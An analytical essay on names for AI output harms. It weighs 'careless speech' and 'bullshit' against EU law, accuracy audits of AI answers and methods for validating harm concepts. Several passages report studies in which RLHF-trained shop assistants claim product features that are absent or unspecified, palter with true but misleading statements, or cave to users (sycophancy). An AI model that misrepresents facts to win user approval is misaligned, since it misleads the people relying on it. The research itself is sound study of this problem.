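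### Seven ways to be careless

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and bias, when delivered in a confident tone, are a greater danger than obvious fabrications and can convince even experts. Because people don't notice these flaws, they repeat them, and companies may then train new models on text that contains them.

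By their definition, careless speech is an answer to a factual request that an average user would reasonably take to be true. It must also have at least one of seven faults:

1. It contains false or invented statements, such as a wrong birthplace.
2. It relies on a single viewpoint where several exist, such as only Western theories in philosophy.
3. It is correct but leaves out context the reader needs.
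4. It gives no sign of uncertainty where there should be some.
5. It cites no sources for its factual claims.
6. It lists references that it did not draw on, some of which may not exist.
7. It summarises a real source inaccurately.

This list is very broad. Read strictly, it covers a chatbot correctly giving the boiling point of water without citing a source, which would be odd to call a harm.

The paper defines careless speech as a kind of text, although it also calls it "a new type of harm". Wachter and colleagues describe the resulting harms separately. One is immediate and occurs when a reader comes to believe something false. The other, which is the only diffuse one, is the slow erosion of shared knowledge and of the habit of testing claims.

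The paper illustrates the erosion with the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up English words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people read the pages, so the mistakes survived. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote something like English with an accent. It may have learned this from Wikipedia, but the paper does not demonstrate this.

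### Misinformation, disinformation and defamation

European Union policy defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive people or to gain money or power. Misinformation is false or misleading content shared without intent to harm. Defamation damages a particular person's reputation, as when ChatGPT invented a report of sexual harassment by a law professor. Careless speech requires neither bad intent nor an identifiable victim.

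Misinformation is the hardest of these to separate from careless speech. Wachter and colleagues say that careless speech is less blatantly false and does its damage more slowly, but these are differences of degree. The wrong date for the Marley museum seems to fit both terms. Unlike misinformation, careless speech clearly includes answers that are true but unsourced or overconfident.

They also distinguish careless speech from bullshit, arguing that developers do train models partly for accuracy. Hyvönen had already used the phrase "careless speech" in 2018 for political talk that creates confusion and stops debate, which is not what AI companies are trying to do.

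### The search for a duty to tell the truth

The term "careless speech" has a legal purpose. Most laws about speech deal with acute harms, such as a ruined reputation or a threat to public safety. Wachter and colleagues wanted a name for the harms these laws don't cover, and searched EU law for a duty that could make companies responsible for them.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds no general duty of this kind. Freedom of expression protects even incorrect statements, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be protected from false content. Some groups do have narrower duties. Journalists should provide accurate information, advertisers must not mislead consumers, and researchers must not fabricate results. Many countries also require archives to keep accurate records.

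Extending these duties to AI companies is difficult, partly because human rights law mostly binds public bodies. Chatbots also fall between existing legal categories. The law regulates medical websites to some extent and doctors much more, but a medical chatbot gives personal advice like a doctor while drawing on the same material as a website. Wachter and colleagues find the duties of archives and libraries the most promising model among those connected with free expression, since people use chatbots to look things up.

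They find a German case about Google's autocomplete even more promising. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued because typing his name produced the suggestions "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. He lost in two courts, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the suggestions infringed his personality rights. Although the court accepted that they reflected other people's searches, it reasoned that users would still expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, and that Google's own program had produced the suggestions.

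The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot, which also produces its own text and leads users to expect something relevant and true. But the ruling required Google to act only after someone told it about a problem, and the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. A wrong museum date damages no one's reputation, so no one could bring the same claim over it.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that providers of both general and specialised language models have a new duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a variety of sources, report publicly on how they did so, and involve the public in decisions about contested topics. A summary from the University of Oxford (2024) adds fact-checking, confidence scores in the answers, and openness about training data.

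### The law in December 2026

The European Union has not adopted anything like this duty. When Wachter and colleagues wrote, it was negotiating an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. They expected little from the directive because claimants would still have had to prove a concrete harm. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It published the formal notice of withdrawal that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers have since split over whether to bring liability rules back.

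The revised Product Liability Directive, which did pass, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if nobody was at fault. However, information such as media content does not count as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The directive compensates people for property damage, lost data and personal injury, which now includes medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A false belief does not fall into any of these categories. If someone was poisoned after a chatbot gave them the wrong dose, a court might have to decide whether the answer was defective software or information.

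Under the AI Act, chatbots face mainly transparency duties, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Users must know that they are dealing with a machine, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, that does not tell them whether its answers are true. Italy has gone further. Since September 2026, its courts have been able to presume that an AI system caused a claimant's harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. But the claimant still needs a harm to sue over, and careless speech usually does not provide one.

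### How often are AI answers wrong?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran the largest study of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies.

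This pattern supports Wachter and colleagues' emphasis on faults other than plain falsehood. However, the graders' employers compete with AI companies for audiences, and the study dates from mid-2025, several generations of models ago. Answers were already improving on questions about the BBC's own news, where the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study and this one, according to ASIS International.

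For the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. But the share of correct answers not fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Oumi also checked the answers with AI, which can also make mistakes.

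More recent audits have looked at individual claims:

- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from spring 2026 against the pages that the Overviews cited. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%.
- *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covered 3,474 Overviews on medical questions. About half of the statements with citations lacked adequate support, and a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.
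- Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated facts or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

The first two results differ greatly for the same product. Medical questions may be harder, but the studies also used different methods, and the results probably depend a lot on how strictly one reads "supported". An unsupported claim can also be true. The UK rules illustrate the third fault on the list, because each answer was correct for somebody.

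Accuracy also depends on how people ask a question. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), AI summaries on Chinese search engines were more than 82% accurate when the true answer was yes, but less than 60% accurate when it was no. Someone who asks whether a false rumour is true therefore has a fairly high chance of getting a wrong answer.

### Do small errors add up?

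The number of AI errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Suppose people get 1 billion answers a month from AI and 10%, or 100 million, are wrong. If the error rate then falls to 2% while use grows tenfold, 200 million of the 10 billion answers will be wrong, twice as many as before.

AI use is growing, and one in five Britons now uses it to access news (Ponsford, 2026). But the total number of errors is easy to exaggerate. The New York Times article concluded that Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year. This appears to assume that every search produces an Overview. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of the trending searches they tried, and at that rate the figure would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

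The larger problem with counting errors is that people would otherwise have got their information somewhere else. In the example, 9 billion answers a month now come from AI instead of other sources. If those sources were wrong 5% of the time, they produced 450 million errors a month, so the total from all sources has fallen from 550 million to 200 million. It would have risen only if the other sources were wrong less than about 1.1% of the time. The Decoder makes a similar point about Oumi's test, which did not check whether ordinary search results would have been better.

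Fewer errors in total could still do more damage if nobody corrected them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite research estimating that AI Overviews cut visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The Scots Wikipedia shows that mistakes can go uncorrected when too few people read a page to notice them.

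To show that public knowledge has suffered, researchers would need evidence about people as well as answers:

- People believe the errors. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that many would, since people who consulted a chatbot usually followed its wrong answers.
- The false beliefs last. Researchers could test people again weeks later, without the assistant.
- People who use AI end up knowing less than similar people who use ordinary search. A long randomised trial could test this.
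- The errors spread into sources that other people and models rely on.

Errors can also travel in the other direction, from a web page into an AI answer. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a fake ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog eating that put Germain first. A day later, Google's answer repeated it as fact.

A repeated survey would test public knowledge more directly. Every year, researchers could ask the public two equally hard sets of questions, one that assistants have consistently got wrong and one that they have got right. Suppose 60% of people's answers to both sets were correct at first. If the figure later fell to 50% for the first set and stayed at 60% for the second, AI would be a likely cause, especially if heavy users of assistants accounted for most of the fall. None of the audits described here measured what users believed afterwards.

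### Objections to the term

Any legal duty to tell the truth requires somebody to decide what is true, and few people would want a government or Google to do it. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body should decide. The duty they propose concerns procedure, such as whether an answer reflects a range of sources and admits uncertainty. This reply is convincing for several of the seven faults. An auditor can check, as Xu and colleagues did, whether a cited page supports a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. The reply is less convincing for balance, because someone still has to decide how many viewpoints an answer about vaccines should include, and a government could abuse that power.

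The word "careless" is also awkward because it suggests a speaker who should have taken care, and a language model cannot care about anything. Wachter and colleagues accept this and place the responsibility on the companies that design the models. But calling a company careless normally implies that it had a duty, and they looked for a general duty of this kind and found none. The name therefore assumes part of what they are arguing for. The word "speech" could even help the companies, since European law protects speech that is wrong.

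Better models might make the term obsolete. Wachter and colleagues think language models will inevitably produce careless speech, because they learn what people often write and not what is true. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they said many models could not base references on real sources, whereas assistants now routinely search the web. But Oumi's results suggest that one fault can worsen as another improves, since Google's answers became more accurate while the links became less useful for checking them. If errors become rarer, people will also have less reason to check, so the remaining errors may last longer.

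### Who uses it

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reviewed the "careless speech" proposal a week after discussing a rival term, "botshit". Researchers who measure the problem tend to use other terms. The EBU counts "significant issues", Xu and colleagues measure "claim fidelity", and Oumi calls answers "ungrounded". A BBC/EBU toolkit for classifying errors includes "over-confident tone" and unverifiable sourcing, which closely match two of the seven faults.

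Of the five conditions for a lasting name, "careless speech" best meets the one requiring a link to a familiar wrong, because everyone knows what it is to repeat something without checking it. It partly meets two others, since people can recognise a wrong date once somebody points it out, and researchers can measure most of the faults individually, though not the erosion of knowledge. The term does less to distinguish the harm from misinformation. No institution needs the term yet, but a regulator would if lawmakers created the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose.

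## Is "bullshit" the right word for AI output?

"Bullshit" is a good word for some AI answers, such as a sales pitch that avoids mentioning a product's main fault. The best-known paper on the subject applies the word to everything a chatbot writes, which is less convincing.

In its philosophical sense, "bullshit" describes a speaker's attitude to the truth, whereas "careless speech" describes faults in a text. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a language model can have such an attitude.

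### Lying and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a book in 2005. Liars have to pay attention to the truth, because they want people to believe something they think is false. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, and they hide this from their audience.

In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false" and that bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to. Suppose a dinner host tells a guest that the wine is from an excellent year. The host is lying if he knows the year was bad, but if he has no idea and only wants to sound like an expert, he is bullshitting, even if the year turns out to have been excellent.

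### Even true answers count

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Others had already called chatbots bullshitters, but Wyatt, in *Output first*, credits this paper with starting the recent debate. It defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divides it into two types:

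- Hard bullshit, which the speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's aims.
- Soft bullshit, which the speaker produces without that intention.

Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to write like a person, not to be accurate. A rock is also indifferent to the truth, but ChatGPT differs from a rock because it produces sentences that look like factual claims.

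The case for calling AI output hard bullshit is more tentative. A chatbot's design gives readers the impression that they are dealing with someone who has beliefs and aims. If we treat giving that impression as the chatbot's intention, then it is misleading people about what it is doing.

Calling ChatGPT's false answers bullshit means calling its true ones bullshit too, because it produces both by the same process. The label applies even when ChatGPT correctly names the capital of France, so it doesn't help users identify which answers to distrust.

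Hicks and colleagues also think "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, has bad practical effects. In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they object that the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally fails. Engineers who think this way may try to fix the errors by giving the system better information, and the 2024 paper argued that such attempts had failed. That assessment now looks too pessimistic, given how well Google's AI Overviews did on short factual questions.

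### Judging the text

In *Cut the crap* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan reply that we should judge whether something is bullshit by the text, whatever produced it. Wyatt summarises three reasons they give. Models trained for accuracy seem to track the truth to some extent, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Comparing them to human bullshitters is also misleading, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth. Finally, a useful account should count only some answers as bullshit.

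Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws its author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but on Hicks and colleagues' account the review is bullshit too.

Some evidence suggests that models can track the truth. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions and instructed them to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. When instructed to tell the truth, each model chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time. When instructed to bullshit, the models behaved very differently from one another. They generally wrote the least reasoning when telling the truth, even though a speaker who didn't care about the truth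 should have less to work out than a truthful one. This suggests that a model following an instruction to bullshit is not simply ignoring the truth.

Gunkel and Coghlan do not define bullshit in detail, but the philosopher Florian Cova does. His definition covers assertions that seem to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry but turn out, on closer inspection, to make a much less interesting one. His example is a French waiter who describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name has some connection with the dish, so the problem is that it leads customers to expect more than they get.

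On Wyatt's simpler definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. People can apply this definition without knowing what goes on inside a model, but it loses Frankfurt's distinction between bullshit and an honest mistake. A stranger who carefully gives you directions to a station that closed last week has not furthered your aims, but it would be unfair to call the directions bullshit.

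The indifference might instead lie in the training. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF rewards whatever gives raters a good impression, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". For example, an assistant with no access to delivery records may say that a package should arrive in three to five business days, because people prefer that to "I don't know". This explanation does not require the model to have attitudes. But DeVilling's claim that truth plays no part in the reward is too strong, because raters do notice some errors.

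### Why not just say "wrong"?

Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit are all metaphors from human psychology. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the things it compares are too different, because their parts can't be sensibly matched, or because the concept it borrows is itself unclear.

They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, but they agree that hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Writing a false sentence is also an action, whereas hallucinating is a kind of perceiving.

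The journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" in 2023 because people who confabulate fill gaps in their memory without meaning to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry object that this kind of confabulation involves seeming to remember one's own past, and a chatbot has no personal past. Other definitions of the word vary too much to be helpful.

Critics of the label object to "soft bullshit" because even its definition assumes that the speaker has an agenda, and they deny that ChatGPT has one. They think the argument for "hard bullshit" shifts attention from the chatbot to its readers and developers. Describing a chatbot as if it had intentions does not give it any. Its developers do have intentions, but there was no evidence that they built it to deceive users, and in any case the metaphor was supposed to explain the chatbot's mistakes.

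Pantsar and Fabry would rather call the output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They worry that some people will take the metaphors literally and believe that chatbots have perceptions or feelings. They also suspect that companies like "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness in their products.

Plain words are probably best for a wrong date or an invented reference. But Pantsar and Fabry's standard for metaphors may be too strict. A computer virus is not alive, but the name helps people understand that it copies itself and spreads. "Bullshit" could similarly remind people that a chatbot's fluency, like a bluffing student's, is poor evidence of knowledge. And "wrong" does not describe an answer that is true but misleading.

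### A measure of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model believes with what it claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. The belief is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the model gives to a statement when asked about it directly. The claim is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The correlation is

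*r* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

where μ₁ is the average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements about a product. It could make claims about them in several ways:

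| Belief | Claims that follow belief | Claims that ignore belief | Claims that reverse belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | True | False |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | True | True |
| 0.1 | False | False | True |
| **Bullshit Index** | **0.01** | **0.86** | **0.01** |

When the model ignores its beliefs, the statements it calls true have an average belief of 0.55 and those it calls false have an average of 0.45. The difference is 0.1, σ is about 0.354 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* is about 0.14 and the index is 0.86. When the model claims the opposite of what it believes, the index is as low as when it is honest, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. This matches Frankfurt's view that liars keep track of the truth. A model that honestly states a false belief also rightly gets a low score.

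However, the index is undefined if a model claims that every statement is true, because there are no statements it claims are false to average. A salesman who says yes to every question without checking would therefore have no score, even though he is an almost pure example of a bullshitter.

The index also identifies only the unusual liar who always says the opposite of what he believes. Most dishonest salesmen tell the truth when it helps them and lie when it doesn't. They may make the same claims as a salesman who says yes without knowing the facts, so no calculation based only on beliefs and claims could tell them apart.

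### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues tested how RLHF affects truthfulness in a simulated online shop with 3,600 scenarios. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as a television with an OLED screen, but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant could also see a list of their features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the desired feature was listed as present, listed as absent or left unspecified. They compared models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

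The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. When the researchers asked directly about the products' features, the models' beliefs had changed much less than their claims, so the models did not seem to have become confused. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29.

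After training, Llama-3-8b had become strongly biased towards good news, but it was still more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent, so it was not completely indifferent to the facts. Its bias could be bullshit or selective lying.

This is good evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can make a model less truthful, but it does not show how much ordinary RLHF reduces truthfulness. The models were small even when they came out in 2023 and 2024, and companies do not train their assistants only to please shoppers who can't check the answers. The effect was also much weaker outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues counted became about 8% to 10% more common.

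### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues identified four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words such as "many experts say", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

In one scenario, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two models had one, at $363 and $302. A third cost $268, but its filter type was not specified. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and added that customers never had to worry about its battery because it had a cord. It did not mention that the filter type was unknown.

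Paltering became both more common and more harmful after training. The researchers scored how well each purchase served the customer and estimated how much each form of bullshit lowered that score. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed slightly above 0.5. Weasel words no longer had a detectable effect. An audit that looked only for false statements would therefore miss the form that did customers the most harm.

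People find these forms hard to identify. The researchers asked 1,200 people to judge answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people checking each answer for each form. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

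This low agreement is a serious problem for "bullshit" as a technical term. If ten people can't agree whether an answer contains weasel words, a company could reasonably dispute any official count of them. The low agreement is partly excusable, though, because the raters saw only the conversation and not the facts the assistant had been given, so they had little chance of noticing what it had left out. Alpha can also be low when nearly every example fits the category, which may have happened with weasel words. An automated judge also matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, so the majority view was not random.

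Weasel words are also hard to define. Liang and colleagues' instructions to the automated judge list "might", "could" and "some" as warning signs, but careful writers also use these words to express doubt. Wachter and colleagues treat a failure to express uncertainty as a form of careless speech. Under these two standards, an assistant could be bullshitting if it writes "this supplement may help some people" and careless if it leaves out "may".

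### Newer models

Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two larger models that companies had already released. GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952, which suggests almost total indifference to the truth. (The correlations printed beside these scores do not match them, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

These scores are less damning than they look. The test used only scenarios where the product had a known fault, and it counted a claim as "true" if the assistant disclosed the fault. A model that read the scenario would presumably believe the fault existed nearly every time. If its beliefs hardly vary, its claims cannot correlate much with them, and the index will be high however often it discloses the fault. The assistants were also playing roles, such as a salesperson trying to sell a car with engine trouble, so a company that wrote such instructions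 would deserve much of the blame.

Nobody seems to have published the index for a current model. BullshitBench, a test with a similar name, covers newer models but measures whether they object to nonsense. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, the test uses 100 nonsensical questions in fields such as law and medicine. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models accepted such questions at least half the time until two Claude models released in late 2025 objected to more than 70% of them. This is encouraging, but a model that recognises a user's nonsense could still mislead a customer.

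### Botshit and careless speech

A chatbot's invention becomes "botshit" when somebody uses it uncritically for a task, so the fault lies in how people use the text. In 2023, for example, a lawyer submitted a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The term avoids the question of whether a chatbot can be indifferent to anything, because the lawyer could have checked the cases. But it does not cover users who were misled despite taking reasonable care, and it places rather little blame on the company that made the chatbot.

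"Careless speech" and "bullshit" point to different cumulative harms. Careless speech mainly concerns errors that build up in the shared record. Frankfurt worried that people who get used to bullshit would stop caring about the difference between true and false.

More accurate assistants would probably do less damage to the record, but their users might stop asking whether anyone had checked an answer. The word "bullshit" draws attention to that habit of not asking, even when the answers are true. Researchers could test for it by following people for a year and measuring how often they check claims from any source. Liang and colleagues measured the outcomes of individual purchases, so their study cannot show whether such a habit is forming.

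"Bullshit" can also cover text that makes no factual claim, such as an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots apologise simply because they echo what people say, and that they may not be the kind of thing that can apologise. Thousands of empty apologies might make real ones seem less meaningful, though this is speculation. "Careless speech" would not cover empty apologies, since Wachter and colleagues limit the term to answers to factual requests.

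### A rude word

"Bullshit" spreads partly because it is vulgar and short, and because people already know that bullshit is bad. People read *ChatGPT is bullshit* more than 400,000 times within weeks of its publication, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating say ChatGPT critics*, which is extraordinary for a philosophy paper. Researchers have also begun to adopt Liang and colleagues' version. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses both "machine bullshit" and "paltering".

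But the word is so familiar that it is hard to keep to one meaning. Hicks and colleagues use it for indifference to the truth, Wyatt uses it for worthless assertions, and in BullshitBench it refers to users' nonsense. *Beyond "Made with AI"* first defines machine bullshit by a model's indifference to truth and later describes it as text optimised for persuasion. Most people use the word for anything they think is untrue or stupid, so it does not clearly differ from existing terms.

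Some people also avoid writing the word "bullshit". KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* put an asterisk in the title of Hicks and colleagues' paper and then switched to "BS". In *According to Hicks et al 2004 ChatGPT is bullshit*, Glessmer (2024) planned to make the paper required reading before any class discussion of generative AI. She noted, however, that a text editor had flagged the word as probably offensive without suggesting a politer synonym.

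Legislators are likely to be even more reluctant. The Take It Down Act calls deepfakes "digital forgeries", though "deepfake" is not a rude word. "Bullshit" is also an accusation, and a statute has to describe conduct precisely enough for a court to recognise it. American defamation law already has a respectable phrase, "reckless disregard", for something close to Frankfurt's idea. A public official who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was.

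## How can researchers tell whether a name picks out one real harm?

A name can be widely used without referring to anything definite. Eighteenth-century chemists used the name phlogiston for a substance they thought burning released, but no such substance exists. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) argues that chemists improved their list of elements by discarding bad candidates, while psychologists keep adding concepts and rarely remove any. One database of psychological tests covers more than 38,000 concepts and 43,000 measures.

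The same thing could easily happen in research on AI harms, which borrows many of its questionnaires from psychology and has the same basic difficulty. Researchers can't observe emotional dependence directly, so they have to infer it from a questionnaire, a test or a rater's judgment. Construct validity is how well such a measure captures what its name refers to.

### Jingle and jangle

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley later described the reverse error, the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement", according to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*.

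Psychologists often use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing. *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* counts 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale". Wulff and Mata point out that psychologists have used the statement "I finish whatever I begin" to measure both grit and conscientiousness.

"Cognitive debt" and "sycophancy" can both lead to the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that things with the same name are the same. Cognitive debt can belong to a person or a team. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy. Some researchers describe a fictional user and check whether the model changes its answers to suit that person. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, but a model that then changes its answer may just be unreliable. Sycophancy also carries a risk of the jangle fallacy,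 the mistake of assuming that things with different names are different, because two researchers renamed it "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper.

The worst confusion is probably over dependence on AI. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. The questions researchers asked often did not match their definitions. Six studies defined the problem as emotional dependence, but only one used questions mainly about that, while four used questions about addictive behaviour. Seven questions in another study came from a scale for fast-food addiction.

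These scales can still score well for internal consistency. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports scores between 0.87 and 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, for widely used ones. Such scores mean that people answer the questions consistently, but not that the questions measure dependence.

*Beyond redundancy* observes that researchers worry more about jangle (different names for the same thing) than jingle (the same name for different things), because standard statistics can reveal that two measures overlap. For AI harms, jingle may do more damage. A regulator who reads that "AI dependence" is correlated with depression could restrict homework assistants because of data about companion chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) offers the sensible partial remedy of using "overreliance" for a single failure of judgment and "overdependence"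 for a long-term pattern.

### Do trained raters agree on cases?

Four tests would catch most of these errors. They check whether trained raters agree on which cases fit the name, whether the measure differs from measures of similar concepts, whether it predicts a bad outcome, and whether that outcome differs from a credible baseline without AI.

Suppose a researcher proposes the name "advice narrowing" for what happens when people who use an assistant stop asking other people for advice. Two trained raters read the diaries of 200 users, and each marks 40 diaries as cases. Both raters mark the same 22 diaries and leave the same 142 unmarked, so they agree on 164 of the 200, or 82%.

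That sounds good, but they would often agree by luck. If each said yes to a random 20% of the diaries, they would both say yes 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, which makes 68% agreement. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.44

Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The raters disagree about people who need less advice because they have retired, so the researcher rewrites the definition to exclude them. On 200 new diaries, each rater again marks 40, but they now agree on 188, and kappa rises to 0.81.

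Real studies show the same gap between raw and corrected agreement. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, three raters judged 48 items. They agreed 80.6% of the time on whether the user had expressed a view for the model to go along with, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.46. Corrected agreement on the final verdict, whether the item was sycophantic, was 0.67.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 for whether an answer was sycophantic, but only 0.35 to 0.46 between pairs of raters for how the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The 0.87 slightly overstates agreement because the raters included the paper's authors, who ought to agree about their own category. It is still far higher than the agreement on forms of bullshit.

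Agreement is also not enough. Any two astrologers will agree on who is a Scorpio.

### Does it differ from its neighbours?

The researcher now turns advice narrowing into a questionnaire and gives it to 1,000 people, along with an existing questionnaire on reliance on AI advice. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.81. Random error in the answers makes this lower than the correlation between the underlying traits. If each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, the corrected estimate is

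0.81 / √(0.85 × 0.85) = 0.95

A person's score for one trait predicts their score for the other almost exactly, so the researcher should merge the two names. The researcher should probably keep the older name, "reliance on AI advice", since people already use it.

*What are we really measuring?* warns that similar wording can make questionnaires look alike even when the psychology behind them differs. If two questionnaires both ask about going to an AI before a friend, some of the correlation between their scores comes from that shared question.

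Researchers can also compare what else each measure correlates with. If two measures capture the same harm, they should have much the same correlations with other variables, such as loneliness and income. In *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, Blötner (2025) notes that experts disagree about how similar these patterns must be. Under one guideline, a similarity score of 0.60 is enough to call two measures equivalent, while several studies have required about 0.90. Researchers abandon a useful concept if the threshold is too low and waste money studying the same thing twice if it is too high.

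Researchers are more likely to mistake two harms for one when their studies are small. In one of Blötner's examples, two measures correlate with an outcome at 0.10 and 0.20. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 950 people, so a study of 500 is too small.

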